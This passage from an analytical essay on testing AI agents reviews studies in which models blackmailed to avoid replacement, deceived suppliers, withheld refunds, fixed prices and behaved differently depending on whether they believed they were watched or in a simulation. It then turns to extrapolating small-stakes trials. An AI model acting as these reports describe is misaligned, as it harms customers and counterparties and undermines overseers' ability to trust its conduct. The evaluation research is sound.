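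In one version, Anthropic added a notice that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. Anthropic ran this version 500 times.

| What Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

These percentages correspond to blackmail in 59 of the 107 runs that the model called real and 21 of the 324 that it called an evaluation, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference does not show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because all 500 runs used the same prompt and the model's own statements determined the groups. The model might also have been more likely to treat the danger as real when it was already reasoning toward blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may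 not reflect the process that produced its answer, so the statements are uncertain evidence of what the model believed.

The effect of the notice is probably better evidence, because the researchers did control whether the model saw it. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether the replacement shared its goals. With it, the total rate was at least 16%, and at most 30% even if every run without a clear statement ended in blackmail. Raising the possibility of a test therefore seems to have cut the rate by more than half, though the notice also included a request for extra deliberation, which may explain some of the drop.

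Anthropic suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless something prompts them to question it. That would help explain the 86% rate without the notice. But the rate was well below that, at 55.1%, in runs where the model decided the scenario was real, so those runs did not fully reproduce its usual behaviour.

Other features of the study make it risky to generalise from these rates. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely in Opus 4 and one other Claude model. Willison quotes Anthropic's caveat that the prompts put many important facts right next to each other, which might make a scenario look staged. Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an outside test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the instructions. Anthropic knew of no comparable behaviour in real deployments when it published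 the study. The four further kinds of misconduct it described in a 2026 follow-up, including covert changes to code and help with fraud, also came from simulations.

### Ruthless conduct in simulated businesses

If agents behave worse when they think a situation is real, tests will make them look safer than they are. Andon Labs' simulated vending businesses suggest that tests can instead make agents look less safe than they are. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated its simulated customers and suppliers. According to the fan site Claude World, it got a 40% price cut by telling one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also bought from competitors. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

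Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, behaved better. It still fixed prices with competitors, but Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception. The model was often aware of being in a simulation, and sometimes excused misconduct because no real people would be affected. At other times it considered what punishments the designers might have built in. In one run it noted that the simulation allowed messages to competitors and had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It decided that price coordination was not clearly against the rules and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

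Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, was worse still. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but proposed it later in the same run. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten.

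Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, so it did not treat all misconduct as acceptable in the simulation. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

These are observations of what the models wrote, and they have the same weakness as the split in Anthropic's blackmail runs. A model that has already chosen to cheat may mention the simulation as an excuse. Cheating may also be the most profitable strategy under the simulation's rules. A real shop that doesn't pay a refund loses customers and may be sued, but a simulated shop faces only the losses its designers programmed.

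Andon Labs has also tried adding a statement to the prompt saying that the agent was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody. Axel Backlund, the company's other co-founder, told Latent Space that the agent behaved worse. He gave no figures and did not name the model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, because Andon Labs chose the wording, the result is more direct evidence that such beliefs affect conduct than anything the models wrote on their own.

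This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that Opus 4 behaved better when it thought it was in a test. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different models, but their prompts also had different implications. An evaluation implies that someone will judge the agent's conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well, whereas a simulation that affects nobody removes a reason, because there are no victims. Opus 4.8's reasoning about its vending business contained both ideas.

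Asking whether an agent thinks a situation is real combines two questions, whether it thinks anyone can be hurt and whether it thinks anyone is watching. In Andon Labs' office shops, the customers were real and staff read almost every conversation. An agent might behave well there out of concern for the customers or because it expects to be judged, and only the first reason would much reassure a business that doesn't monitor its agent.

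The closest thing to a comparison between a simulated and a real shop involves Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran Andon Market. Petersson included it among the models that repeatedly lied or formed cartels in simulation. Press reports about the real shop describe odd stock and forgotten schedules rather than cheated suppliers. The model may have behaved better with real people, but it also had less opportunity to misbehave, because Luna, the shop's agent, had no rival agents to collude with, few customers to refuse refunds to, and an operator that approved its large purchases.

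### Fictions in real deployments

An agent in a real deployment may also have good reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. Project Vend's first phase had a simulated email tool and a disguised wholesaler, and Anthropic calls parts of the arrangement "somewhat deceptive". Anthropic mentions the agent's discovery of the Slack messages when discussing the episode in which the agent claimed to be human, but doesn't know whether the discovery contributed to it.

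The fictions were useful because a shopkeeping agent with a working email account could have bothered real strangers. In the original Vending-Bench, the agent that protested about "unauthorized fees" also reported them to the FBI as cybercrime. Smith argued that an experiment should be relevant to its purpose, whether or not it looks realistic. By that standard, a disguised wholesaler does little harm to a test of how the agent treats customers, unless the agent sees through the disguise and starts to doubt that the customers are real too.

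Telling the agent that everything is real may not help much. Backlund points out that models go through many simulations in which people tell them they are in the real world. If nine out of ten prompts describing a real business come from simulations, the description alone should leave an agent 90% sure it is in a simulation. Backlund and Petersson both doubt that models will reliably recognise the real world when they are in it. The serious mistake would be to treat real customers as Fable 5 treated simulated ones. Andon Labs gives this uncertainty as a reason for running real shops as well as simulations.

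Doubting that a situation is real can also affect how well an agent performs. Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation and ordered too little, possibly for this reason. An agent with the same doubts might run a real shop badly without cheating anyone.

### What operators should check and report

Operators can start by publishing exactly what they told the agent about its situation, every part of the setup that was fictional, and who would bear any losses. Anthropic did much of this for Project Vend, so readers can judge which results the fictional parts might have affected.

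They should also search the agent's messages and reasoning for signs that it thinks it is in a test, and report how often these appear and what the agent does in those runs. Press reports tend to omit how often. Retail Systems, for instance, says that the models in a later simulation "knew" they were in one. A model may say it is in a test in some runs and not in others, as Opus 4 did with identical prompts. A search will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so finding no mentions would not show that the agent believed its customers were real.

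Researchers can learn more by controlling what the agent believes about its situation. An operator could save a shop agent's state just before a customer asks for a refund, then restart many copies with different information. Some copies would be told that the customer is real and others that the customer is simulated. Within each group, half would also be told that someone will review the conversation. If refunds depend on whether the agent thinks the customer is real, it is responding to the possibility of harming someone. If they depend on whether it expects a review, it is responding to being watched. The operator should use only simulated customers, since an agent that wrongly thinks a real customer is simulated might cheat them.

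The copies may not believe what they are told, so the operator should also ask some of them, in separate runs, how likely it is that the customer is real. Their answers might be unreliable, but if the answers don't vary with what the copies were told, the experiment has probably failed to change their beliefs.

About 20 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between Opus 4's two blackmail rates, but distinguishing a 10% rate of cheating from a 5% rate takes more than 400 in each. A single month in a real shop can't provide that many comparable decisions, so operators will need saved copies to find out whether an agent's behavior depends on what it believes about its customers.

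## Inference from small stakes to large ones

A bounded stake keeps a trial affordable, but people often want to use the results to make decisions about much larger sums. An operator who has watched an agent manage $10,000 for two months may wonder whether to trust it with $10 million. The argument that the small trial can answer this has five premises:

1. The agent acts the same way when more money is involved.
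2. Its counterparties act the same way too, and the larger sum doesn't attract new ones.
3. The environment responds the same way, so a large order gets about the same price as a small one.
4. Losses average out, so a good average in the trial makes a disastrous loss later unlikely.
5. The larger task calls on the same skills.

If all five conditions hold, an agent that earns 2% on $10,000 should earn about 2% on $10 million. If one fails, the agent usually performs better in the trial than it would with more money.

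### Larger numbers in the prompt

A larger stake can affect a model's choices only through the text it receives, but models sometimes respond to numbers in ways their operators didn't intend. Before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues tried the guidance "allocate up to 33%". Some agents treated this limit as a target and kept trading to get back to it. Sums of money could also have unintended effects. For example, a model might act more cautiously when given a balance of $10 million because most of the text it was trained on about such accounts was cautious.

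Operators can test whether an agent takes different risks with larger sums without putting up the larger sums themselves. They can take saved prompts from the trial, multiply every sum of money by 1,000 in half of them, and compare the share of the account that the agent risks in each half. However, the agent may not treat the larger amounts as real.

An agent with a larger budget will often have a different scaffold too. The newsroom vending machine's agent could spend $80 per purchase on its own, but few companies would let an agent spend $1 million without further approval. Extra approvals should make the larger deployment safer, but they also make it a different system from the one tested in the small trial.

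### How people respond to higher stakes

Economists have run many experiments on how people behave when more money is at stake. The results are relevant to an agent's human customers, trading partners and supervisors. They are at most a weak guide to the agent itself, though it might imitate human caution because its training data came largely from people.

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports that the review found higher pay improved performance, especially in decisions where extra effort helps. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) summarises the review's overall result as little effect of stakes on behaviour, though people's performance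 may vary less when the stakes are higher. A company's purchasing department would probably look for flaws in an AI agent's pricing that a customer buying a $3 drink may not bother to look for.

Stakes clearly matter in choices about risk. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rose in steps from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes with real cash and sometimes hypothetically.

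| Increase in payoffs | Safe choices at the original stakes | Safe choices at higher hypothetical stakes | Safe choices at higher real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

At the highest stakes, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 participants chose it only when the $346.50 was certain. The samples at 50 and 90 times the original stakes were small, but people became more cautious with each increase in stakes. When the money was hypothetical, their choices hardly changed as the stakes rose, so asking customers how they would treat an imaginary $1 million deal is probably a poor way to learn how they would treat a real one.

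Participants made the low-paid choices first, which could have exaggerated the effect. But when they repeated those choices at the end, they went back to between 5.3 and 5.5 safe choices on average. Holt and Laury's follow-up, subtitled *New Data without Order Effects*, still found more caution when the real payments were higher. In large deals, cautious people are likely to want deposits, inspections and guarantees, which an agent that has only sold lamps to colleagues has had no practice at negotiating.

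Higher stakes can also make people easier to bargain with. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse splits they consider unfair, but refusing a 20% share costs them $2 when the sum is $10 and $2,000 when it is $10,000.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, 2011). The largest sum was about $410, or roughly a year's income. They set up the game to encourage low offers, because otherwise there might have been too few unfair offers to study. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), people refused more than a quarter of the offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, but only one of 24 at 20,000 rupees.

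With only 24 offers at the highest stake, the true refusal rate there could be as high as about 20%. Refusals also fell as stakes rose in an earlier experiment in Slovakia by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe. The refusal rate was 17.1% when the stake was 2.5 hours' wages, 12.1% at 12.5 hours' wages, and 8.8% at 62.5 hours' wages. Inexperienced players behaved much the same at every stake, and the differences appeared only over repeated rounds.

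Offers seem to depend much less on the stakes than refusals do. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that ultimatum offers differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between low and high stakes. When the other person had no power to refuse, higher stakes reduced offers by 0.14 standard deviations, which is still small. The meta-analysis covered only offers, so it doesn't contradict the Indian result about refusals. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest that two effects may partly cancel out, since at high stakes the proposer loses more money both by offering generously and by being refused.

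These findings suggest that a small trial could underrate an agent that bargains hard. Colleagues may turn down an insulting offer for a $20 lamp, but a person who badly needs a $20,000 payment might accept an offer that is proportionally just as low. The findings may not apply to large business contracts, because a firm, unlike a player in an ultimatum game, can usually negotiate further or go to a competitor.

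### Attackers and the size of the prize

A larger sum also attracts people who would have ignored a smaller one. Let *p* be an attack's chance of success, *V* the prize and *c* the cost of trying. For someone who cares only about the average profit, the attack is worth trying if:

*pV* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*V*

An attempt that costs $30 in time and fees is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above 30% for a $100 prize, or above 0.003% for a $1 million prize. At $30 per attempt, an attack that works once in a thousand tries would cost an average of $30,000 to succeed. That is far more than a $100 prize, but with a $1 million prize it would leave an average profit of $970,000, provided the operator didn't notice and fix the weakness first.

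An agent can look safe in a small trial because few people had a reason to attack it. Suppose each attempt to exploit an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A small shop that uses the agent and attracts ten attempts has a 1% chance of losing to at least one of them, while a fund that uses the same agent and attracts a thousand has a 63% chance.

A larger prize also justifies better preparation. An attacker could spend $50,000 building a copy of the agent to practise on, or bribing an employee for its instructions, and still expect a profit from a $1 million wallet. The contents of an office fridge would not justify that expense. Larger stakes would therefore raise the success rate per attempt as well as the number of attempts.

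The condition leaves out some important motives and deterrents. The newsroom journalists, for instance, put in far more effort than the value of the machine's stock could explain. Large thefts are more likely to lead to a police investigation, which makes them riskier to attempt. Operators can also strengthen their defences as the sums grow.

Organisers could make small trials more realistic by paying a bounty to anyone who tricks the agent. If a wallet holds $100 and the bounty is $100,000, attackers have reason to try hard, but the agent never controls more than $100, though the organiser must be able to pay the bounty. The APort contest worked in a similar way, but its top prize of $5,000 was probably too small to attract professionals who might attack a real bank.

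### Losses from agents' wallets

Large losses from agents' wallets are evidence about a model only if the model contributed to them. In the eight main deployments, the most that anyone persuaded an agent to send was Freysa's prize pool of about $47,000. AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies, lost more than twice as much in March 2025, about 55 ETH. But this was an ordinary account compromise, in which the attacker broke into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions there. A more sceptical model might have obeyed them too, because they came through its operators' own system.

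Some cases combine both problems. In the $5 MacBook episode, a better model might have been more suspicious of the impostors, and a scaffold that showed verified identities would have made the deception harder with any model.

A company should count stolen passwords when deciding how much money to put in a wallet, but not when comparing models. Some safeguards limit the damage from both stolen credentials and fooled agents. In DX Terminal Pro, the account that placed the agents' trades could swap tokens but could not withdraw funds, change a user's settings or use other blockchain programs. Someone who fooled an agent or stole that account's key could still have made it trade badly, perhaps by selling it a worthless token, but could not have withdrawn the money directly.

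### Orders that move the price

Large orders use up the best offers and then have to accept worse ones, which traders call *price impact*. A common rule of thumb puts the cost, as a share of the amount traded, at roughly:

σ × √(*Q*/*D*)

where σ is the asset's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order and *D* is the total amount traded per day.

Suppose an asset has a daily volatility of 3% and $10 million of it changes hands each day. An agent can earn 0.5% per trade before price impact. On a $10,000 order, price impact costs about 0.1%, and the agent makes about $40. On a $1 million order, price impact costs about 0.95%, and the agent loses about $4,500. The agent breaks even at about $280,000, and the most it can expect to make on a single trade is about $206. The agent's skill is real, and a small trial might measure it correctly, but it is worth very little.

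Zhang and colleagues kept the positions in Prediction Arena too small to affect prices, so even a large profit would not have shown whether the same strategy could work with a hundred times as much money.

Price impact also gives successful traders a reason to stay silent. In the example above, 28 traders using the same method with $10,000 each would have about the same effect on the price as one trader with $280,000, and none of them would make any money. Publishing a profitable method invites this competition, so Izydorczyk is probably right to expect silence. The published trials may therefore understate how well the best private agents trade. But companies that sell trading agents have an incentive to publicise their winners.

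Many copies of an agent can move prices just as one large account can. Most of the DX Terminal Pro agents that rushed into FEET controlled modest sums, but together they were a very large buyer. A company that tests one copy and then gives the same agent to a thousand customers greatly increases the stakes, even if no account grows.

### Rare losses and the rule of three

A trial can also miss rare failures. The calculation for Freysa's 481 refusals works for deals too. After *n* independent deals without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly *e*^(−*np*) for small *p* and equals about 5% when *np* = 3.

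Anthropic honoured 186 deals in Project Deal. If none of them was a serious failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/186, or about 1.6% per deal. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an organiser would need about 30,000 deals without a serious failure. The organiser would also have to define serious failure beforehand, because a mistake that was minor when an agent bought a duplicate snowboard would be serious if it bought a duplicate factory.

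The 186 deals were not fully independent. If failures depend mainly on the instructions each person gives, the 69 participants are a better measure of the sample size, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.3%. Some failures could also affect a whole market at once. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so a message that fooled one might have fooled many others. For failures of that kind, a week without one is closer to a single observation, which is too little to rule out even a high failure rate.

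Even an accurate average can be misleading when one loss is large enough to end the business. Suppose an agent makes 2% on 99 deals out of 100 and loses the entire stake on the other one. Its average profit is 0.98% per deal. An operator who risks $20 at a time from a budget of $100,000 can expect to earn close to that average over many deals, but one who puts the whole budget into each deal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them.

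The fourth premise is therefore reasonable when each loss is small compared with the operator's total wealth and the losses have separate causes. Both conditions are easier to meet in a small trial. An organisation that can easily replace a $10,000 account may be unable to replace one holding $10 million.

### Skills that a shop does not need

An agent running a shop must track stock, charge more than it pays and recognise forged documents. These skills also matter in larger organisations. But many high-stakes situations also depend on coalitions, threats, secrecy or commitment, and running an office vending machine gives an agent little practice at most of these.

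Coalitions are especially hard to test in a shop, where most deals involve one buyer and one seller. Suppose three companies can share $300 million if any two of them agree on a split. If two of them agree to take $150 million each, the third can offer one of them $160 million to switch sides. The company now left out can break up that deal with a better offer. To do well, an agent has to judge who will keep a promise and who is already talking to someone else, and being good at pricing doesn't help much with that.

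A threat works only if others believe it. In an ultimatum game, a person who is known to refuse anything below 40% will probably be offered at least 40%. The experiments in India and Slovakia suggest that such a threat becomes less believable as the stakes rise, because refusing means giving up more money. An agent could therefore learn from small deals that firmness works, then find that nobody believes its threats in a large one.

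An agent also has trouble making credible commitments, because its operator can overrule it, as Anthropic did after the false election in its office shop. A counterparty who knows this has less reason to trust the agent's promises or fear its threats. In a shop, the usual result is a disappointed customer, but in a merger negotiation the other side might refuse to deal with the agent at all.

Small trials provide some evidence about whether agents keep secrets. The Project Deal agent that advertised its $100 budget for a bike may have cost its user little, but a company that announced the most it would pay to buy a competitor could lose millions. The mistake can show up in small deals, so a cheap test was enough to find it.

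The amount of money often matters less than the structure of the task. Claude Opus 5 broke truces in the vending simulation, which is better evidence of how it treats allies than a profitable month in a real shop would be. A researcher studying coalitions would probably learn more from a $300 game between three agents than from a shop with a $300,000 budget.

### What caps hide

Limits on capital, leverage and tools make trials safe enough to run, but they can also prevent the behaviour that researchers most want to observe. In Prediction Arena, for example, the agents had tools only for trading, searching the web and keeping notes, and staff monitored the runs. The trial therefore couldn't show whether an agent would move money to another account, collude with another trader or hire someone to find private information.

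The cap of 15% of the account per market had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly sees a 90% chance of an event when the contract costs 60 cents. The full Kelly formula would put 75% of the account on this contract:

(0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75

The cap would cut a bet of 75% of the account to 15%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may hold back a model with good reason to be confident. It also limits the losses of an overconfident model. If the true chance of winning were only 50%, a model that bet 75% of its account would lose all of that money half the time. With the cap, it can lose at most 15% of its account on the contract, so its record may look much like that of a more careful model.

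Grok 4.20's largest loss on a single settled position was $927.64, while GPT-5.2's was $124.12. This suggests that Grok took larger risks even under the cap, although one position per model is little evidence. These figures don't show how much either model would have bet if it could have used the whole account.

Organisers could recover some of this information by recording what an agent asks to do before the software blocks it, as the operators of DX Terminal Pro did. If an agent repeatedly tries to bet its whole account, the operator finds this out without losing the money. This works less well once the agent knows about the cap, because it may stop asking for more. In a simulation, organisers could leave the cap out of the instructions or remove it for some copies of the agent.

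A simulation can safely remove the limits on an agent's money and tools, but it lacks real counterparties. A real-money trial includes them, but its limits prevent some dangerous actions. Combining the two would often be better than using either alone. Researchers can use the trial to observe how people respond to the agent, then rerun saved situations from it in simulation to see what the agent would try with more money and tools.

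### Why failure tells more than success

Suppose a large deployment has all the difficulties of the small trial and some of its own, such as more skilled attackers and orders that move the price. Suppose also that, of 100 agents, 40 fail the trial and would fail the large deployment for the same reasons, 30 pass the trial but would fail the large deployment because of the new difficulties, and 30 would succeed at both.

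Without a trial, an agent chosen at random has a 30% chance of succeeding in the larger deployment. Failing the trial lowers this to zero, but passing raises it only to 50%. The newsroom agents' acceptance of forged documents is therefore a serious warning. A month without incident there would have been much weaker evidence that the agents were ready to manage a company's accounts.

Failure at small stakes isn't conclusive, because some difficulties shrink as the stakes grow. If the Stockholm café's sales grew tenfold, its token bill might grow much less. A model in a trading contest may have had bad luck. The organisers can also cause failures that ordinary businesses wouldn't face, for example by inviting 70 journalists to attack a vending machine or by requiring high leverage on every trade.

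Closer supervision can also prevent a failure from recurring. A finance department would probably have stopped the newsroom agent from buying a live fish, however persuasive the journalists were. But if a large deployment depends on people catching such mistakes, the operator should count the cost of those people and measure how many mistakes they miss. Reviewers who have approved a thousand sensible purchases may no longer read carefully enough to catch a bad one.

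The cause of a failure can become stronger or weaker as the sums increase. Trusting a forged document becomes more dangerous, because a larger prize gives forgers more reason to produce better forgeries. Losing track of an order probably happens just as often, but costs more. High fixed costs become less important. Two agents with the same loss in a small trial could therefore deserve very different treatment, and the operator couldn't tell which was which from the balance alone.

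An agent's success in a trial can be more reassuring when the trial is harder than the intended use. If skilled attackers had free attempts, full access to the agent's code and a $100,000 bounty, and still failed for six months, an operator could reasonably trust the same system with a $1,000 wallet. The evidence would be weaker if the operator then gave the agent new tools, since attackers could try to exploit them.

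### Raising the stakes in stages

An operator could start with a $100 limit and multiply it by ten each time the agent completes a stage safely, reaching $1 million after four increases. Each higher limit would attract some new attackers and reveal some new effects on prices, but the operator could lose no more than it had chosen to risk. This is much safer than moving an agent straight from running an office fridge to managing a large fund.

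It would also be slow. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one deal in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 independent deals without a failure. At one deal an hour, day and night, each stage would last about four months, and the agent would need 16 months to reach $1 million. By then its developer would probably have released a better model. An operator who switched to it would have to repeat at least some stages, because the old record belongs to a different system.

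A safe record at one stage is limited evidence about the next. In the Indian experiment, refusals almost disappeared only at the highest stake, so someone who had stopped one level lower would have had little warning of the change. Price impact is easier to predict because it grows fairly smoothly with trade size, so an operator could measure it at several sizes and stop before it used up the profit.

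The hardest problem is that attackers can wait. Suppose someone discovers a trick that would empty the agent's wallet while the limit is $100. They could use it immediately or wait until the limit reaches $1 million. Ignoring the delay and the risk of arrest, waiting pays more on average if the trick has more than a 0.01% chance of still working by then. Several months without a theft might therefore mean either that the agent is secure or that people who know how to rob it are waiting for a higher limit.

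A bounty for reporting weaknesses early would give attackers a reason not to wait, but it might have to be large. An attacker who sees a 10% chance of stealing $1 million later would expect to make $100,000 by waiting. A smaller bounty could still be enough for people who don't want to commit a crime, or who worry that someone else will report the trick first. Operators could also change the agent's instructions and checks between stages so that old tricks are less likely to work, but each change would make the agent's earlier record less informative.
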